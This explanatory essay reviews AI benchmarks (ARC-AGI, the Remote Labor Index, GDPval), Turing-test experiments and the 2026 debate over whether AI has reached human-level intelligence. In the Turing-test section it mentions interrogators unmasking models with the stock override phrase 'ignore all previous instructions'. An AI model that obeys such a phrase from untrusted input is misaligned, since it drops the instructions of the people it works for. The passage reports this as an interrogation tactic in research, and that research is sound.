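The foundation believes that this happened with the two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its paper describes how a laboratory could do it. A model generates puzzles similar to the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden puzzles would differ much from those the model had practised.

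Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC-AGI does. Its training data clearly included such puzzles. But the public puzzles had been available since 2019, so this doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations.

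Competitors have openly trained for the tests, which has raised their scores. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 scored 24%, using artificially generated puzzles and extra training during the test. In December 2026, four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with openly available AI and no internet access, as her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms.

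The ARC-AGI-3 competition is more revealing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists its limits as one graphics chip, nine hours and no outside connection. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Standard harness. The two systems played different sets of hidden games under different conditions, so the scores don't establish which is better. But if a system built specially for these games can do about as well as a leading general-purpose model, a high score doesn't require a general system. An early entry from 2025 supports the same point. It was a fairly small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by exploring widely until something worked.

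Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from practice on similar games. OpenAI may have improved the model's general reasoning, trained it on many kinds of game, or trained it on games made to resemble those in the test. The official leaderboard is supposed to exclude systems specially prepared for the test, but ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data. Still, Astra's result with plain memory and no tools is better evidence of general skill than a competition entry's, because the same model also does mathematics and legal work.

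A game from outside the series would be a useful check. OpenAI cites an example from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so even this case involves a lot of prior knowledge.

The foundation's other remedy is to keep making new tests. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A new kind of test is most informative when it first appears, before anyone has trained for it. The most informative result on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be the 0.5% score in March, although the memory problem that OpenAI later found probably lowered that score too, making it less conclusive than it looked.

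### Whole jobs for paying clients

A laboratory that trains its AI to do paid work is at least training it to do something useful. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made it with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and cover 23 fields. They include architectural drawings, 3D models, video animation, audio, web applications and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and was priced at $200. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours, an average of over 25 per project, so a minority of projects must be much larger than the rest.

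An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare this work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports these results from about eight months later:

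| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is far too large to be luck. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only about five projects, so their order could easily change with another sample.

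Some early agents delivered files that were corrupt or in the wrong format. Others left out part of the order. For example, an agent might supply a video much shorter than the client had asked for. Others finished the job at a quality no client would accept, or drew a house that changed shape from one picture to the next, so the client couldn't use the set even if each drawing was good by itself.

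### Why GDPval's scores are so much higher

Similar models look much more capable on GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet, and it comes with any files the worker would need. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

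When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2 that December. When models lost, it was often because they hadn't followed all the instructions, and sometimes because the layout was poor.

In the autumn of 2025, the best models did as well as professionals on nearly half of the tasks in GDPval and 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results can be right because the two sets contain different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models produce well. Many Remote Labor Index projects require a film, a building plan or a 3D object, so the agent has to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks wrong.

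The tasks also differ in how much of the work somebody has done beforehand. A GDPval task is a well-defined piece of a job that an expert has separated from the rest. A freelance project has a clear brief too, but the agent has to divide it into pieces, do them all and make them fit together. Errors compound across the pieces, so an agent that does each of ten pieces acceptably 85% of the time will get the whole project right only about 20% of the time.

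GDPval is evidence of breadth, which supports the claim that specialised training has produced general skill. A model that can write both a care plan and a legal brief isn't narrow by any ordinary standard. But a high score can't show whether a model transferred skill from other tasks or practised similar ones, because laboratories pay for training environments in this kind of office work. The common factor in benchmark scores has the same limitation. OpenAI wrote the test and also sells models for the occupations it covers.

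The Remote Labor Index results are harder to explain by practice alone, because the index includes work that developers have concentrated on much less than programming. If programming skill had carried over fully to every kind of computer work, an agent as good at writing software as Fable 5 should have completed more than a sixth of the projects. But the share completed rose more than sixfold in eight months, with models sold mainly for programming and office work, so some of that skill probably did spread to design and animation. The completed projects may also be concentrated in a few fields, which the average would not show, so the results by field matter more here than the total.

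Both tests also leave out work that isn't done on a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public building projects before bidding opened. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, then drew up prices and a marketing plan. It did a lot of competent work with little direction, but it had not yet produced a business with customers. The article calls Fable "almost" AGI under a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and notes that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

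## Whether Turing's machine has arrived

To win Turing's game, a machine has to hold a typed conversation on any subject the interrogator picks, which is close to what language models already do. It doesn't have to run a business or finish a freelance project. Researchers have run the game with several models, and some have won. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that Turing's vision had come true.

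### Two witnesses on a split screen

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known of these experiments, whose first results appeared in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people who take part in online studies for pay.

Interrogators used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system. Both witnesses tried to pass as the human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the human. Each participant played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness. Across 1,023 games, the median length was 4.2 minutes and eight messages per conversation, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four messages.

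The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because if they couldn't spot it, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean very little.

Every language model received a basic prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. The prompt also included the rules, some recent news and facts the participants would have in common, such as their pay or the courses on offer. A longer version, the persona prompt, also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the system for the human.

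| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the person 50% of the time. They picked Llama with the persona about that often. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona far more often, so they usually took it for the person and the person for the machine.

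Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin in either group. The basic prompt already described the game and the goal, and the model's training text surely contained plenty of slang. GPT-4.5 could play a shy nineteen-year-old when told to, but it didn't come up with that approach itself. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen similarly saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

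Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the result. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and a language model with none would say it was an AI. Turing would probably have agreed, since he expected programmers to prepare a machine for the game, including by having it make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But the researchers deserve some of the credit for the 73%, since they chose the character after trying five prompts on seven models.

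Turing's imaginary witness had to defend a line of verse and find a checkmate, but few interrogators in these games asked anything as hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests how human a system seems rather than how intelligent it is.

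### A forecast met and a standard overshot

Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona and in 64% without it, so both versions fulfil the forecast, about 25 years late. ELIZA came within seven percentage points of the threshold. The threshold is evidently low, since GPT-4.5 without the persona met it even though interrogators usually identified it correctly.

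Turing's storage estimate was much further off. He thought 10^9 binary digits would be enough, but at 16 binary digits per weight, a common format, Llama's weights alone take up about 6.5 × 10^12, some 6,500 times as many.

The game's own standard is harder to apply because it compares the result with the man-and-woman version, which Jones and Bergen didn't run. They used 50% as the threshold instead. GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odd by that measure, because an interrogator who knew about the result and reversed every verdict would identify the machine correctly 73% of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never outperform people at this game, and that a score above 50% is a sign of a faulty experiment.

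Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time because they compare each witness with their own idea of a person. Real people differ in how well they fit that idea, and a machine can fit it better than most of them, just as it can write better poetry than most people. The human witnesses might have scored as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old. This explanation seems reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on what interrogators believe about machines. Some interrogators, for example, chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

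### Longer games and tougher judges

Five minutes leaves little time for a hard question, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Llama's rate among online participants had been 65% in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still mistook Llama for the human more often than not.

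Rahimov and colleagues made the game stricter in other ways. The interrogator and the human witness worked together, and each earned 50 cents, plus a 50-cent bonus if the interrogator identified both witnesses correctly. A short quiz removed people who hadn't understood the instructions, and nobody had to switch roles. A model that could pass in two-minute chats with a single partner failed this version. The stricter game changed the length, the number of witnesses and the incentives at once, so it isn't clear which change exposed the model. Length alone seems unlikely to be the reason, since these conversations had about 14 messages, fewer than in the games GPT-5 won.

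Results for earlier models vary widely. According to Rahimov and colleagues, interrogators with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that in an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it only 60% of the time. Those players had no second witness for comparison, and some of the humans were pretending to be bots.

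Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finland and expected the model to lose, because developers have much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a suitable prompt rather than inventing a character themselves. It proposed a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and doesn't write in lists. This partly answers Bergen's complaint that models can't work out how to seem human, although the researchers still had to ask for the prompt.

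They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

*IR* = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 for perfect judges and 0 for guessing. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or 0.03. Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They took it as a sign of a person in 23 rounds of questioning and were right in only two.

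This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, because they were answering another player's questions at the same time. The software also gave the model target lengths for its answers to match the person's. With 36 verdicts, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right more than twice as often as wrong. The model passed because the result didn't differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study.

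The judges in these experiments were mostly members of the public. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their knowledge of language models, but they left testing specialists in AI or psychology to future work. Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest test so far, a 2025 game among rock climbers. The model got the slang and facts of climbing right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. People with first-hand experience of a subject can apparently find gaps that small talk doesn't reveal.

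### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) rely on more than the imitation game. The four work at UC San Diego, in fields from philosophy to data science. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in each of them.

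They then arrange the evidence in three tiers:

1. *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. *Expert level*: gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the leading models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any person reaches it either.

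Chen and colleagues draw their conclusion from this evidence by inference to the best explanation, a form of the abduction that Larson thought machines lacked. People can't observe a colleague's general intelligence directly. They infer it because it best explains how she can follow a joke, plan a trip and find the mistake in a proof. Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to a machine that does all these things.

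They spend much of their argument rejecting requirements they consider unfair. They answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories and biases. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and nobody doubted his intelligence. That example is weaker than it looks, because Hawking had spent about two decades moving around and handling things before his illness. Their more general point is stronger, that no individual can do everything, so a machine that falls short somewhere may still be as general as a person.

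Some low scores look better when an agent is compared with one person instead of many specialists. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about a sixth of the projects. Professionals completed them all, but it took 358 freelancers, and hardly any of them could deliver a building plan, an animation and a web application. A freelancer could learn to do all three, however, given a few years.

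The inference to the best explanation is also less secure for a model than for a colleague. A person who speaks well, wins olympiad medals and writes good stories can't have practised everything she might be asked, so general ability is easily the best explanation. A model may well have practised thousands of tasks like the ones in the tests. Broad practice could therefore also explain its results, and the evidence in the first two tiers doesn't show which explanation is right. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3, matter to this argument because practice is less likely to explain success on them.

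### Two replies

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their short response in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that high scores on well-known tests are not enough to show this. They say a machine can pass some tests, including the Turing test, by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy.

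Some critics compare language models to pigeons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring general ability from success at any one task. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who argue from success at a great many tasks, a range that pigeons have not shown.

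When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while the models tended to give firm answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. In medical tests, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't using it. Their answers also became unstable after small changes to the questions. Faults like these would matter to people working at any hospital or newspaper, whatever they think of the term AGI.

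They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is weak evidence about AI's ability, because firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable system. Their claim that models struggle with long jobs soon became outdated, given what agents could do on a computer by the end of 2026.

Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He writes that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of the next token. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He thinks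 that establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

No computer program could meet that condition, because its mechanism always accounts for everything it does. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his condition seems to rule it out for any machine that people design and understand. Oddly, it would also mean that human beings would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells. But a calculator can add even though its circuits fully explain its output, so a complete explanation of behaviour need not mean that intelligence is absent.

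His letter also depends heavily on the word "known." Engineers know the training procedure, but Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Knowing the mechanism can still help in a more modest way. If researchers find that a model stored the answer to a test question during training, they have a good reason not to credit it with solving the problem.

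### Facts and words

Some of this dispute is about facts, and experiments could settle it. They could test whether a model's answers hold up when somebody changes the details of a question. They could also test whether a model can do a kind of task that nobody trained it on, though outsiders would need to know much more about the training data to check. Experiments so far haven't settled how well today's models would do in a long game against expert judges.

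Other parts of the disagreement are about what "general intelligence" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count the lack of lasting goals against today's models, while Chen and colleagues say that autonomy isn't part of intelligence. The two sides could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about this. Reliability is also partly a matter of definition. How often a model fails is a fact, but people have to decide how often it can fail and still count as generally intelligent, and most would want to hold it to roughly the standard they apply to each other. Vannacci's objection is almost entirely about the definition, since he doesn't dispute what the models can do.

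The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and argues that the question itself is flawed. Human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This fits GPT-5's uneven scores on tests of different abilities. The disagreement still matters, because someone deciding whether to hire a person or buy a machine needs to know which abilities human-level intelligence includes.

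Whether the machine can go on learning is a factual question that matters on almost any reading of the word. Turing's plan for building it also centred on this ability.

### The child machine, part by part

Turing wanted to start with a simple program and educate it. Today's language models match parts of this plan surprisingly well.

A neural network begins much like the blank notebook Turing described, with random weights and a program that is tiny compared with what it will learn. Developers chose the simpler of his two designs, which has no built-in system of logic.

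Turing's machine and the language model start to differ in how they are educated. Turing's pupil has a teacher and can reply, as Helen Keller could. In pretraining, the network learns by predicting an enormous amount of text, and nobody explains anything or notices what it has misunderstood. Later stages are more like lessons. As Turing planned, developers reward the model for following instructions, and a user can afterwards explain a new task to it in a paragraph. But unlike his pupil, the model already knows the language before developers start rewarding it.

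Reward works much as Turing said, and it conveys as little information as he expected. He planned to give the machine most of its information through other channels, and developers do the same when they pretrain a model on text before training it with rewards.

Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child, but language models train on far more words than any child hears or reads. A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of twenty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 70,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since Llama learned several languages and far more facts than any one child does, and a child also learns by seeing and touching. But Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear from infancy, learned to write well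 from a tiny fraction of that text, so she had some way of learning that pretraining lacks.

AI products differ most from Turing's machine in how they learn after training. His machine was supposed to keep what it learned from each lesson and build on it. The typical product's weights stay fixed, as GPT-3's did, so a lesson given in the prompt is lost once that text is gone. Products get around this by saving notes and adding them to later prompts.

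A model can do a lot with notes. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning. But those games last hundreds of moves, while a job lasts years. Experience also changes how an employee sees things. A biologist who has looked at ten thousand slides recognises a macrophage without consulting her notebook, and it is far from obvious that she could teach someone else to do this through written notes.

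Companies could keep training the weights instead, but new training often damages old skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The negative transfer in the training experiments looks similar. But when models were trained on mathematics, imitating solutions damaged their other skills and reinforcement learning didn't, so the problem depends on the method and may be solvable. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 kept training during the test, which shows that updating a model while it works can help on one kind of puzzle. Continuing such updates for years and across many subjects is much harder. A company would also have to keep checking a product that was different for every customer and changed every day.

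At present, most lasting learning happens between versions. Customers' corrections may go into training the next model, which then replaces the current one. This looks more like the search for a good child machine, which Turing compared to evolution, than like a child learning at school.

### A win without the education

A system can therefore pass Turing's test without being developed by the method he proposed. Under the rules of the game, however GPT-5 acquired its abilities, it wins if it can mislead interrogators as often as a person would.

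Turing did care about learning for another reason. In 1951 he made clear that he didn't accept success in a given range of tests as adequate proof of intelligence. The imitation game was meant to avoid this problem by letting the interrogator ask about anything, since nobody can prepare for every question. Training a machine on most of what people have written comes closer to that than he could have expected. Small talk, such as asking about a witness's weekend, doesn't make the preparation any harder.

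So the missing part of his method may still show up in his test if the game is long enough. Anything a witness could learn in five or fifteen minutes fits in the prompt. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or several hours. A more demanding interrogator could return every day for a month to teach both witnesses a trade that neither had heard of, and then examine them on it. The exam would show whether the machine, working from its notes, could do as well as a person who had learned from her mistakes.
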